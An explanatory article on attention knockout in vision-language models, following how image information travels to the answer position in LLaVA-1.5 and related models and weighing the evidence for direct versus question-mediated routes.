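# Attention Knockout and the Path from Image to Text in Vision-Language Models

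## How an image reaches the words of an answer

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. Many such models turn the image into a series of vectors and place these in the same input sequence as the words of the user's question, so that a language model processes the two together. Information about the image then has to reach the point where the model produces its answer. Researchers use attention knockout to find where this happens by blocking chosen connections inside the model and measuring how much worse the answer gets.

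The path also matters for correcting a model's mistakes. Some methods do this by strengthening attention from the answer position to the image. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that such a method acts on only one of the paths the information could take.

### From photograph to tokens

Suppose a photograph shows a dog lying on a bed, and the user asks, "What is on the bed?" Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) put this question, among others, to an openly available model called LLaVA-1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. LLaVA is an adapter-type model, which means its builders joined an existing image encoder to an existing language model with a small network, the adapter. By Neo and colleagues' count, the language model contains more than 95% of the parameters in the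 7-billion-parameter version.

The encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. It takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. It outputs one vector for each of the 576 patches. Inside the encoder, every patch can exchange information with every other, so the vector for a patch on the dog's ear may also contain information about the rest of the scene.

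The adapter converts these vectors into a form the language model can use. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA, the adapter was a single matrix that multiplied each patch vector. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer network for LLaVA-1.5. Either way, the output is 576 image tokens, each a vector of the same length as a word's vector. At this stage, translating an image token back into the model's vocabulary yields nothing meaningful.

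Text is simpler to process. A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each. LLaVA's chat format adds "ASSISTANT:" after the question to mark where the reply begins. The tokenizer breaks this marker into five tokens (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*). The fifth is the colon, which is the final input token and is called the last position. The model uses its vector to predict the first token of the answer.

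Counting each word and the question mark as one token, the sequence from the image onward looks like this:

| Group, in order | In the example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | patches of the photograph | 576 |
| Question tokens | What, is, on, the, bed, ? | 6 |
| Template tokens | the pieces of "ASSISTANT" | 4 |
| Last position | the colon | 1 |

Experimenters sometimes change what occupies the last position by writing the start of the model's reply. Neo and colleagues started the reply with "It is a", so the word "a" came last and the model only had to supply "dog".

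### What a layer does

The language model in LLaVA-1.5 is Vicuna, a stack of 32 layers in the smaller version and 40 in the larger. Each position in the sequence has its own vector, and this vector passes upward through all the layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes two further vectors and adds them on:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention step, and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the feed-forward step. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. That output stays available to later layers unless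 one of them cancels it.

The feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position $i$ separately and adds the result at that position. It therefore cannot carry information from the "bed" token to the colon.

Attention is the step that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, each with its own matrices. Leaving out a normalisation step, a single head adds the following to position $i$:

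$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, h_j$$

The vector $h_j$ is the previous layer's output at position $j$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which are fixed after training, determine what the head extracts from that vector and how it writes the result to position $i$. To compute the attention weight $A_{ij}$, the head computes a query vector from position $i$ and a key vector from each position $j$, and scores how well they match. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Position $i$ "reads" position $j$ when it takes in information from $j$ in this way, and the link between them in a given layer is called an attention edge.

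Knockout experiments depend on attention being the only module through which one position can communicate with another, a premise that *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) states explicitly. Before the first layer, the vector at the colon represents only the colon. If the model then answers "dog", everything the photograph contributed to that answer reached the colon along attention edges.

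### The causal mask

The condition $j \le i$ in the formula is the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Language models have this restriction because they are trained to predict the next token, and a position that could attend to later ones would have access to the token it has to predict.

The causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, so the order of images and text determines what information each token can use. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the usual order in training as a system message, then the image tokens, then the question. Question tokens can therefore attend to image tokens, but not the reverse. The system message comes before both, so its tokens cannot carry information about the image or the question.

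Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, tested the effect directly on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed it a picture of a living room with a television and a sleeping cat and asked either "What sport is on TV?" or "What is the cat doing?". They compared the image-token vectors from the two runs by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. With the image first, the similarity was 1.000 at every layer. With the question first, it fell with depth and ended at 0.825. The first result follows from the mask and would hold for any picture, but the second was measured on only one.

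The image tokens for the dog photograph are therefore the same whether the user asks what is on the bed or what colour the wall is, so processing at those 576 positions cannot pick out the dog as relevant to the question. The model has to make that selection at positions that have access to the question, when they attend to the image tokens.

Some models partly relax the mask. Gemma-3 lets tokens within one image attend to each other in both directions, but they still cannot attend to a question that follows the image. If the user puts the question first, it does affect the image tokens. That order is less common, and Abhinandan and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on four of the five models they tried. The routes below assume that the image comes first.

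### The possible routes

The mask leaves only forward moves, and with four groups of tokens it is easy to write down every way from the image to the last position:

- image→last
- image→question→last
- image→template→last
- image→question→template→last

On the first path, the direct route, the colon reads the dog patches directly. On the second, the text-mediated route, a question token, perhaps "bed", takes in information about the dog from the patches, and the colon later reads that token. On the third path, the tokens that make up "ASSISTANT" collect the image information. Because they come after the question, they can take in information from it that then affects what they read from the image. The fourth path adds a relay to the text-mediated route.

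Each attention head reads the vectors output by the previous layer, so information can move only once per layer along these paths. If "bed" reads the dog patches in layer 10, the colon can read the result only in layer 11 or later. The direct route needs just one layer, which can be any layer, while the longest of the four paths needs at least three, with its moves in the right order. Knowing the layers where each kind of edge matters therefore also gives evidence about the route.

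The routes also differ greatly in their number of edges. In the 32-layer model, 576 × 32 = 18,432 edges run directly from the image tokens to the last position. Another 110,592 run from the image tokens to the six question tokens, but only 192 run from the question tokens to the last position. The model may use several routes at once through different heads, and information can also move among the image tokens before it passes to other positions.

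Template tokens are few, but they make experiments harder to compare. Researchers group them differently, so two experiments that both block "the text" may block different tokens. Salazar and colleagues leave them out of their set of text tokens and acknowledge that visual information could pass through them unblocked. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) counts them with the answer. Kim and colleagues test them one by one alongside the words of the question.

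### Why watching the model is not enough

The model computes its answer from a single vector, the one at the colon after the final layer. It multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every word in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The vector is a sum of everything the layers added, and the total doesn't show which edge supplied which part. Changing the input and watching the output doesn't identify the path either, because replacing the dog with a cat should change the answer to "cat" on all four paths.

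Finding information about the dog at some position does not show that the answer draws on that position. Attention copies information without removing the original, so the image tokens, the "bed" token and the template tokens can all carry information about the dog while the colon draws on only one of them.

Researchers can read attention weights directly from the model, but a weight is only one factor in what a head adds. A large weight from the colon to the dog patches therefore does not show that those patches affected the answer. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it carries over, and the second depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$. If these matrices shrink a token to a vector of length 0.1, a weight of 0.6 on that token adds a vector of length 0.06. A weight of 0.05 on a token that comes through with length 4 adds a vector of length 0.2, more than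 three times as long. Even a large addition may make no difference to the answer if later layers cancel it or do not use it.

Kim and colleagues measured how closely attention weight matches importance to the answer. They asked models to name the main object in photographs and kept 200 that the models got right. They then cut many different combinations of heads off from the image, recorded the score of the correct answer each time, and fitted a linear regression to estimate each head's contribution. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these estimates showed no significant correlation with the weight that the heads placed on the image. Heads in the early layers gave it a lot of weight but contributed little. Weight and importance matched better for individual image tokens, with a correlation of 0.70, but many tokens with high weights were unnecessary. Some of those were probably attention sinks, which are uninformative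 tokens that attract weight anyway. The experiment covers one simple task, but it is enough to show that attention weight is not proof of use.

Another common tool, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from an intermediate layer to show which words the model would predict if it stopped there. This shows what information the vector contains, but not whether any other position uses it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on some language models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

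Researchers have to intervene in the model to tell the routes apart. Attention knockout does this by blocking attention between chosen positions, but teams that have used it disagree about the result. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the image reaches the answer through the question tokens. Neo and colleagues concluded that the last position takes information about objects directly from the image tokens. Salazar and colleagues, who relied mainly on a different intervention, found both routes in the same model, with the task and the prompt affecting which one it uses. The choice of model can hardly explain the disagreement between the first two teams, because both ran LLaVA-1.5, but the difference in their questions may. Neo and colleagues asked the model to name an object. Zhang and colleagues asked about attributes, categories, positions and comparisons, and three of their six question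 types included the right answer alongside a wrong one.

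## How attention knockout works

Attention knockout began as a way to study how text-only language models recall facts. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues gave models the start of a sentence, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". To predict it, a model has to combine the subject (Beats Music) and the relation (is owned by) at the last position. Geva and colleagues disabled attention edges and observed what went wrong, much as geneticists disable a gene to find out what it does.

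The experiments used GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28, with about 1,200 sentences for each. They blocked attention from the last position to either the subject or the rest of the sentence, in a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. This suggests that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

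When a narrower block let GPT-2's last position attend to only one token of the subject's name, the prediction usually stayed the same if that token was the final one, which is the only token in the name that can attend to all the others. Geva and colleagues also translated the attention output at the last position into words. For 68.2% of the sentences, the top word in at least one layer matched GPT-2's final answer. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30.2%, which suggests that the last position often extracts the answer itself from the subject tokens.

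Zhang and colleagues applied the method to vision-language models. They blocked image→last and question→last edges, as Geva and colleagues had done with parts of a sentence, and also blocked image→question edges. Together, the three tests cover the direct route and both steps of the text-mediated route.

### Blocking an edge

Knockout works through the mask $M_{ij}$, which an attention head adds to the match score $s_{ij}$ before the softmax:

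$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}+M_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}+M_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors, and $d$ is their length. The causal mask sets $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity when $j$ comes after $i$, which makes the weight zero because $e^{-\infty}$ is zero. Knockout puts minus infinity in more places:

$$M_{ij}^{\ell} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } j > i \\ -\infty & \text{if } i \in R,\; j \in S \text{ and } \ell \in W \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

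$R$ is the set of positions that are blocked from attending to the positions in $S$, and $W$ is the set of layers where the block applies. In the dog example, blocking image→last means that $S$ contains the 576 image positions and $R$ contains only the colon. The mask applies to every head in each of these layers, so no head can move information directly from $S$ to $R$ there.

The first index here is always the position that reads, as in Geva and colleagues' formula and in *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024). Geva and colleagues call this position the "source", while Zhang and colleagues use "source" for the position the information comes from. Zhang and colleagues also put that position first in their knockout formula, although their causal mask puts the reading position first. Taken literally, their formula would only stop image tokens from reading the question, which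 they already cannot do, so the output would not change. The large drops in their results show that they blocked the edges they describe in words.

A block leaves the image tokens in the sequence, and any position outside $R$ can still attend to them. With image→last blocked, for example, "bed" can still take in information about the dog, and the colon can still attend to "bed". The colon also keeps any information it received in layers before the block.

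### What happens to the other weights

Suppose the colon attends to two image tokens, with exponentiated scores of 4 and 2, and two question tokens, with exponentiated scores of 3 and 1. The softmax divides each score by the sum of all four, which is 10. Blocking the image→last edges reduces the sum to 4.

| Token | Exponentiated score | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image token 1 | 4 | 0.40 | 0 |
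| Image token 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Question token 1 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Question token 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Blocking the image tokens multiplies each question token's weight by 2.5. In general, if the blocked tokens held a share $m$ of the weight, every other weight is multiplied by $1/(1-m)$. Knockout acts before the softmax, so the remaining weights rescale automatically, as Salazar and colleagues note. Setting the image weights to zero after the softmax would have left the question weights at 0.30 and 0.10.

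A derivation in *CAR* (2026), which deals with discarding image tokens to save computation, helps to show what this does to a head's output. It splits the output into an average over the image tokens and an average over the text tokens:

$$o = m\,\bar{v}_{\text{img}} + (1-m)\,\bar{v}_{\text{txt}}$$

Each $\bar{v}$ is the weighted average of what the head extracts from that group. Blocking the whole image leaves only $\bar{v}_{\text{txt}}$, so the output changes by $m(\bar{v}_{\text{txt}} - \bar{v}_{\text{img}})$. If the head extracts nothing from the image tokens, $\bar{v}_{\text{img}}$ is zero, but the output in the example still goes from $0.4\,\bar{v}_{\text{txt}}$ to $\bar{v}_{\text{txt}}$. Knockout can therefore disturb a model even when the blocked tokens contributed no information.

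In *VisiPruner*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a case of this in LLaVA-1.5-7B. When they stopped text tokens from attending to the image in the first two layers, the score on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 61.95 to 57.41. They then moved all the attention weight on the image onto one randomly chosen image token instead of deleting it. This hid almost the entire image but left the weights on the text unchanged, and the score rose to 61.98. The loss had come from the disturbed weights, since the model could do without nearly all the visual information in those layers.

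In the middle layers, the same control gave the opposite result. Blocking lowered the score to 51.73, and moving the weight onto one token lowered it further, to 49.42, so the model did need to attend to the image in those layers.

Geva and colleagues found a similar problem with text. Blocking the first position of a sentence substantially lowered the answer's probability, regardless of which token was there. When they left that position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. The peaks remained in both models, so blocking the first position had made the drop larger but had not caused the peaks.

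Researchers can avoid the rescaling with other interventions, such as mean ablation, which replaces a vector with an average vector. But most work on the route from image to text has kept the original mask, so the resulting drops in performance reflect both the lost information and the increased attention to text.

### Choosing which layers to block

Experimenters also have to decide how many layers to block at once. In a 40-layer model, the main options look like this:

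| Design | Layers blocked | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10 | Whether the answer suffers when only this layer's edges are missing |
| Sliding window | 6 to 14 | Whether it suffers when a stretch of layers is missing |
| From a layer onward | 10 to 40 | Whether enough information has crossed before layer 10 |
| Every layer | 1 to 40 | Whether the model can answer without these edges at all |

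Blocking a single layer is the most precise test, but it can easily miss a transfer. Suppose heads in layers 9, 10 and 11 can all copy information about the dog to the "bed" token. If only layer 10 is blocked, "bed" may already have the information from layer 9, and it can still receive it in layer 11 because the image tokens keep their vectors in the residual stream. The answer barely changes, even though layer 10 normally takes part in the transfer. Geva and colleagues call this problem information leakage and block a range of layers to reduce it.

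They used windows of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. Zhang and colleagues also used nine. The window moves through the model one layer at a time, and each result is plotted at the window's central layer.

Blocking a window of layers makes it harder to tell which layer matters. A nine-layer window centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14, so a drop at that point on the graph could come from any of them. If layer 10 alone mattered, every window centred on layers 6 to 14 would include it, and the graph would show a trough nine layers wide. The graph can be even more misleading when information crosses in two separate layers. If it crossed only in layers 8 and 12, all windows centred on layers 8 to 12 would block both, and the trough would be deepest across that whole range, including layer 10, where nothing crossed. A nine-layer window also covers a larger share of a smaller model.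 Nine layers are 28% of the 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 22.5% of the 40 in the 13-billion-parameter version.

Several teams have tested how much the window width matters. In their supplement, Zhang and colleagues tried windows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 15 layers on LLaVA-1.5-13B, using questions that offer a choice of two attributes, such as "wood or metal". Cutting question→last edges lowered the answer's probability by 2% or 3% with a one-layer window, about 30% with nine layers and roughly 60% with fifteen. Cutting image→question edges lowered it by about 20% with one layer and about 70% with seven.

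The question→last drop stayed in the middle layers at every window size, and image→last never showed a critical drop. But the two dips in the image→question graph, both in the lower layers, gradually merged into one as the window widened. A researcher who tested only the widest window would therefore have reported one stage of transfer instead of two.

Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, blocked attention across windows of 1, 5, 9 and 13 layers in models that answer questions about video. Blocking a single layer caused only marginal drops, whereas the three wider windows caused substantial ones. Geva and colleagues found the same pattern in one test on GPT-2, where blocking the non-subject words in one layer had no significant effect, although wider windows showed that those words mattered. A small drop from a one-layer block is therefore weak evidence that the edges are unimportant.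 A wide window may overstate their importance, because it disturbs more attention weights and can be expected to do more damage whatever the edges carry.

Blocking attention in every layer from a chosen one onward prevents the information from getting through at a later layer. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel used this design and varied the starting layer. If blocking from layer 20 makes the answer worse but blocking from layer 40 does not, the model needs the attention between those two points. They also blocked every layer except a band in the middle to test whether that band is enough by itself.

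Kim, Kim and Han used long blocks to check their nine-layer windows for leakage. They stopped the tokens of each video frame from reading earlier frames, first in the lower half of the model and then in the upper half. Across five tasks, the model lost between 18.0% and 60.8% of the answers with the lower-half block and at most 1.7% with the upper-half block. Extending the block layer by layer made little further difference once it covered the early and middle layers, consistent with the results from the nine-layer windows.

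### Measuring the damage

Most knockout graphs show the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer:

$$\text{change} = 100 \times \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1}$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of a word in a normal run and $p_2$ is its probability with the edges blocked. If "dog" falls from 0.80 to 0.32, the relative change is −60%, but the model may still answer "dog", because the remaining 0.68 could be spread over many words, none of them above 0.32. If "cat" took 0.55 of it, the answer would change, but the relative change for "dog" would still be −60%.

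The relative change also doesn't show the starting probability. A fall from 0.10 to 0.04 is also a 60% drop, though the absolute change is much smaller. And a small drop can change the answer when two words have similar probabilities. If "dog" falls from 0.45 to 0.42 while "cat" rises from 0.42 to 0.45, the answer changes to "cat", but the relative change for "dog" is only about −7%.

Its advantage is that it detects effects too weak to change any answer and can also show improvement. When Kim, Kim and Han blocked the last position from attending to the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the probability of the right option rose.

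The probability usually refers to the first token of the answer, which may be only part of a word. Geva and colleagues give the example of "Wash" for "Washington". Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests on the last token of each answer and found similar patterns.

Accuracy shows directly how often the answer changes from right to wrong, but it may not fall to zero because a model can guess. Salazar and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-4B without any image and got 24% to 25% correct on their three tasks with coloured shapes. A block that hid the image completely should lower accuracy to about that level, so a score of 25% on these tasks would be no better than guessing.

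The scoring rule in Salazar and colleagues' main format compared only the probabilities of valid answers, such as "left", "right", "above" and "below". A model could therefore give most of its probability to an irrelevant word and still count as correct, as long as the right answer was more probable than the other valid answers.

Neither measure suits a long description, which has no single correct word. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel asked models to describe images and used another language model as a judge. The judge listed the objects in the original description and in the one produced under knockout, then matched the lists. From the matches they calculated precision, the share of objects in the new description that were also in the old one, and recall, the share of the old objects that survived. The F1 score combines the two:

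$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

One test photograph shows pigeons around a bagel. The judge found three objects in the original description: a pigeon, a bagel and a plastic spoon. When attention from the generated words to the image was blocked in every layer, only the pigeon remained in the description. Precision was 1, recall was 1/3, and F1 was 0.5. The model also wrote that the pigeon was defecating, which the original description had not mentioned. The judge counted no invented objects, so this mistake did not lower the score.

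In these experiments, an F1 score of about 0.8 means practically no damage. Blocking only the late layers hardly affected the descriptions, yet the average score was only about 0.8, mainly because the judge did not always identify objects in the same way. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel found a similar level of error among human raters. A score of 0.4 is therefore half of what an undamaged model would get.

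A 60% drop in probability is not comparable to a 60% drop in accuracy, because the two measure different things. Reporting both makes an experiment easier to interpret.

### Why experimenters keep only correct answers

Knockout studies usually use only questions the model answers correctly. If the model answers "horse" for a picture of a dog, it may have misread the image or guessed, so a fall in the probability of "horse" is weak evidence about how correct visual information reaches the answer. Geva and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Kim, Kim and Han all filtered their data this way.

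The filter lets through some lucky guesses, especially on questions with two options. It also sets the starting accuracy at 100%, so accuracy can only fall and any disturbance will look harmful, even one unrelated to the chosen edges.

A random control can test whether a drop in score is due only to the number of attention edges removed. Kim, Kim and Han kept only the 42% of edges that their knockouts had marked as important in one video model, and its benchmark score barely changed, from 51.5 to 51.2. When they kept the same number of edges at random, the score fell to 40.1. Both tests removed the same number of edges, so that number could not explain the difference.

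Selection also affects which tasks enter the experiment. Zhang and colleagues drew their questions from GQA, which they divided into 15 groups by format and subject. They dropped the simplest yes-or-no questions and looked for groups where LLaVA-1.5-13B scored above 80%, adding two high-scoring subtypes for variety. They excluded open questions about an object's category because the model got only 62.88% of them right. Those questions are the closest match in GQA to the object naming that Neo and colleagues studied, so the accuracy filter partly explains why the two teams' tasks differ.

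Wrong answers can still be studied separately. Kim, Kim and Han traced the probability of wrong answers and found that information moved from the video to the question to the last position much as it did for correct ones. The errors seemed to arise earlier, while the model was combining the video frames.

### The procedure

For a nine-layer window and the relative change in probability, the steps are:

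```
choose sources S and readers R      # image→last: S = image, R = last

for each question the model answers correctly:
    run the model normally
    a  = first token of its answer
    p1 = probability of a

    for each layer c in the model:
        W = layers c-4 to c+4, leaving out any that do not exist
        run the model again, and in every layer of W, in every head:
            set score[i, j] to minus infinity for i in R, j in S
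            apply the softmax
        p2 = probability of a
        store 100 * (p2 - p1) / p1 under layer c

for each layer c:
    plot the average of its stored values
```

The method requires many runs but no training. Testing one kind of edge on all 5,525 questions that Zhang and colleagues collected would take up to 221,000 blocked runs for a 40-layer model.

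## The view that the image passes through the question tokens

On this view, visual information moves from the image tokens to the question tokens, and from there to the last position. If that is right, blocking image→last should do little harm to the answer, while blocking image→question or question→last should do a lot.

Zhang and colleagues found roughly this pattern in models that answered short questions about photographs. Kaduri and colleagues tested a much larger model on writing whole descriptions. The model could still write a rough description when none of the tokens it generated could attend to the image, but it failed completely when the instruction tokens could not attend to it. These two studies are the strongest evidence for the text-mediated route, although both also contain results that a purely text-mediated account can't explain.

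### Short answers about photographs

Zhang and colleagues tested four adapter-type models from the LLaVA family. Two are the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. The others, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B and Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B, split a high-resolution image into sections and encode each one separately, so the number of image tokens varies. The last model also uses Llama 3 in place of Vicuna. All four share an image encoder and have similar training data, so they are easy to compare, but agreement among them is weak evidence about models built in other ways.

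The questions came from six groups in GQA:

| Type | Questions | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChooseAttr | 1,000 | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | Wood |
| ChooseCat | 1,000 | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | Bed |
| ChooseRel | 964 | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? | Right |
| CompareAttr | 570 | What is common to the bike and the dog? | Color |
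| LogicalObj | 991 | Are there either women or men that are running? | No |
| QueryAttr | 1,000 | In which part of the image is the dog? | Left |

The main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, with a nine-layer window:

| Edges blocked | Where the answer suffered | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| image→last | Almost nowhere | Slight, and only for QueryAttr |
| question→last | Middle layers | Up to about 30%, for ChooseAttr |
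| image→question | Layers 0 to 4 | About 60% on average over the six types |
| image→question | Around layer 10 | About 21% on average over four types |

The four types in the last row are the three "Choose" types and QueryAttr. CompareAttr and LogicalObj showed a smaller dip at the same depth.

The image→question result is the most important of these. Blocking those edges in the early layers cut the probability of the right answer by more than half, even though the colon could still attend to every word of the question about the door and every patch that shows the door. The block should have hardly mattered if the colon normally took its visual information straight from the patches.

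The question→last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because blocking these edges hides the question itself as well as whatever the question tokens have collected from the image. A model that read the door patches directly would still need the question to determine whether to give the door's material or its position, so a drop in performance is compatible with every route.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, cutting the link from the question to the colon caused a much smaller drop than cutting the link from the image to the question. If all the visual information passed through both links, the two drops should be about equal. When Zhang and colleagues blocked question→last, no question type except ChooseAttr dropped by more than about 20%, and LogicalObj dropped by only about 7%.

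One likely reason is leakage. A nine-layer window leaves 31 layers in which the colon can attend to the question, and the drop for ChooseAttr roughly doubled when the window grew to fifteen layers. The path image→question→template→last may also have stayed open, because the pieces of "ASSISTANT" can attend to the question tokens and the last token can attend to those pieces. Zhang and colleagues define the blocked set as the positions of the question, although their diagram shows the question and "Assistant:" entering the model as a single text input.

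They also blocked the last position from attending to itself, which made almost no difference. They took this to mean that the input at that position contains nothing crucial for the answer. The test can't quite show that, because the residual stream carries the colon's vector to later layers whether or not the colon attends to itself. It does show that a knockout at the last position isn't always harmful.

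### What the question tokens read, and when

The two dips in the image→question graph suggest that the question tokens read the image twice. To find out what they read each time, Zhang and colleagues split the image tokens into two groups, using the boxes that human annotators had drawn around objects in the GQA photographs. For the question about the door and the bed, one group would contain the patches that overlap either object, and the other would contain the rest of the room. The researchers then blocked the question tokens from reading one group at a time.

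Hiding the rest of the room accounted for most of the early drop, and hiding the door and the bed accounted for most of the drop near layer 10. Zhang and colleagues infer that the question tokens first take in general information about the whole scene and, a few layers later, information about the objects the question mentions.

The evidence is better for the later stage than for the early one. Blocking the patches that show the right objects does the most damage at a particular depth, even though those objects often fill only a small part of the picture. The early drop has a less specific cause. The other patches usually outnumber the object patches, so blocking them removes more attention weight and disturbs the model more, whatever they contain. In Fan and colleagues' control experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, almost the whole image could be removed from the first two layers without any loss,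 which is another reason to doubt that the early drop is all real transfer.

Image encoders sometimes produce a few vectors that are much longer than the rest and hold information about the whole image instead of their own patch. If those vectors fell in the "other patches" group, they alone might explain the early stage. To test this, Zhang and colleagues set a length threshold that picked out an average of 3.3 of the 576 image tokens, left these tokens out of both groups, and reran the experiment. The order of the two stages stayed the same, but the deepest drop for QueryAttr shrank from roughly 70% to roughly 40%, and most of the other types also showed smaller drops. These few tokens therefore seem to cause a good part of the early drop, either because they summarise the scene or because they receive a lot of attention weight.

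The other models support the same order of events with different strengths:

- In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the early drop is much smaller. Blocking image→question costs ChooseAttr about 20% at most, against about 70% in the larger version, and the patches outside the relevant objects matter less.
- LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B shows both stages, despite its different handling of high-resolution images.
- Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B shows only one dip when the whole image is hidden. Splitting the patches reveals that the general ones matter more in the lower layers and the relevant ones matter more in the layers that follow.

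The smaller LLaVA-1.5 also reverses which of the two links matters more. For ChooseAttr, blocking question→last causes a drop of up to about 40%, twice the drop from blocking image→question. This is less surprising if the question tokens can make up for nine blocked layers by reading the image in the others, but the 60% figure still applies to one model rather than the whole family.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues found that the image changes the vectors at the question positions. Using ChooseAttr questions, they translated each question token's final vector into its ten most probable words, once with the image→question edges intact and once with them blocked. The two sets of words overlapped much less when the block covered the lower layers, which is also where it hurt the answer.

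Attention only delivers that information, and the feed-forward steps seem to do more to build on it. When the researchers deleted the feed-forward outputs at the question positions in the first nine layers, the overlap between the two sets of words fell by about 90%. Deleting the attention outputs in the same layers reduced it by about 60%. Both deletions are drastic, so the results are better evidence that both steps matter than of how much each contributes.

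### Which words receive the image

The study's appendices show that this route depends more on some question tokens than on others. In "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", the words "wood" and "metal" matter most. Blocking the last position from attending to the correct option lowered the answer's probability. Blocking it from attending to the wrong option raised the probability, presumably because the question became easier. Hiding the rest of the question had only a small effect.

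This is partly because these words come at the end, where the causal mask lets them attend to the image and nearly all of the user's question. Zhang and colleagues found that the rest of the question influences the options in lower layers, and that the options influence the last position in higher ones. Around layer 10, the correct option also takes in much more information from the image than the wrong one, which takes in almost none. In this example, information therefore most plausibly passes from the image patches of the door to the word "wood", and then to the colon.

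ChooseRel questions put their options in the middle. In "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", the word "right" comes before "bed", so it can't attend to the full question. In these questions, the last position depends much less on the correct option, and most of the visual information goes to the object names and the other words. The information passes through the text in both cases, but which words relay it depends on the question's wording.

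Object names relay information differently. For the three question types without such answer options, hiding the object names from the last position hurt performance less than hiding the other words. The name "dog" may help the model find the right patches, or pass information to later words, without the colon at the last position attending to it directly.

One objection to these results is that the questions themselves may favour the text-mediated route. All six example questions name the things to look for, and three also name the candidate answers. When "wood" is already in the prompt, the model only needs to mark it as the right choice. QueryAttr, which offers no candidate answers, was the only question type where blocking image→last had a slight effect.

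The objection limits how far the result generalises, but the text-mediated pattern also appears without answer options. CompareAttr has no candidate answers either, and blocking image→last had no notable effect on it. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, two sets of questions that require outside knowledge as well as the image. On OK-VQA, where questions are open and have no answer options, blocking image→question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 80%, and blocking question→last lowered it by about 12%. However, none of these experiments tested simply naming what is in an image.

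### When the answer appears

If the last position receives visual information from the question tokens in the middle layers, the answer should begin to form at that position in about the same layers. Zhang and colleagues tested this by applying the logit lens to the last position after each layer.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the probability of the correct word in lower case rose from nearly zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle of the network, depending on the question type. It then fell as the capitalised form replaced it after the 20th layer. The model seems to arrive at "wood" about halfway through its layers and capitalise it later. In Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B, the capitalised word appeared without the lower-case form coming first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the line break this model tends to put at the start of its reply may cue a capital letter.

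The timing fits the text-mediated route well, since the answer appears after the image→question transfers and during the question→last transfer. But the curve would look the same if image information reached the colon directly in the same middle layers, so the logit lens shows when the answer appears without confirming the route.

Zhang and colleagues also tested deleting the image tokens from the last 20 of LLaVA-1.6-13B's 40 layers. The prompts averaged 2,022 image tokens and only 11 question tokens, so the potential saving was large. The deletion left accuracy intact and cut running time by about 40%. Other positions had evidently collected all the visual information these answers required by the halfway point. However, the deletion cuts off both the question tokens and the last position from the image, so the result can't show which of them had collected the information.

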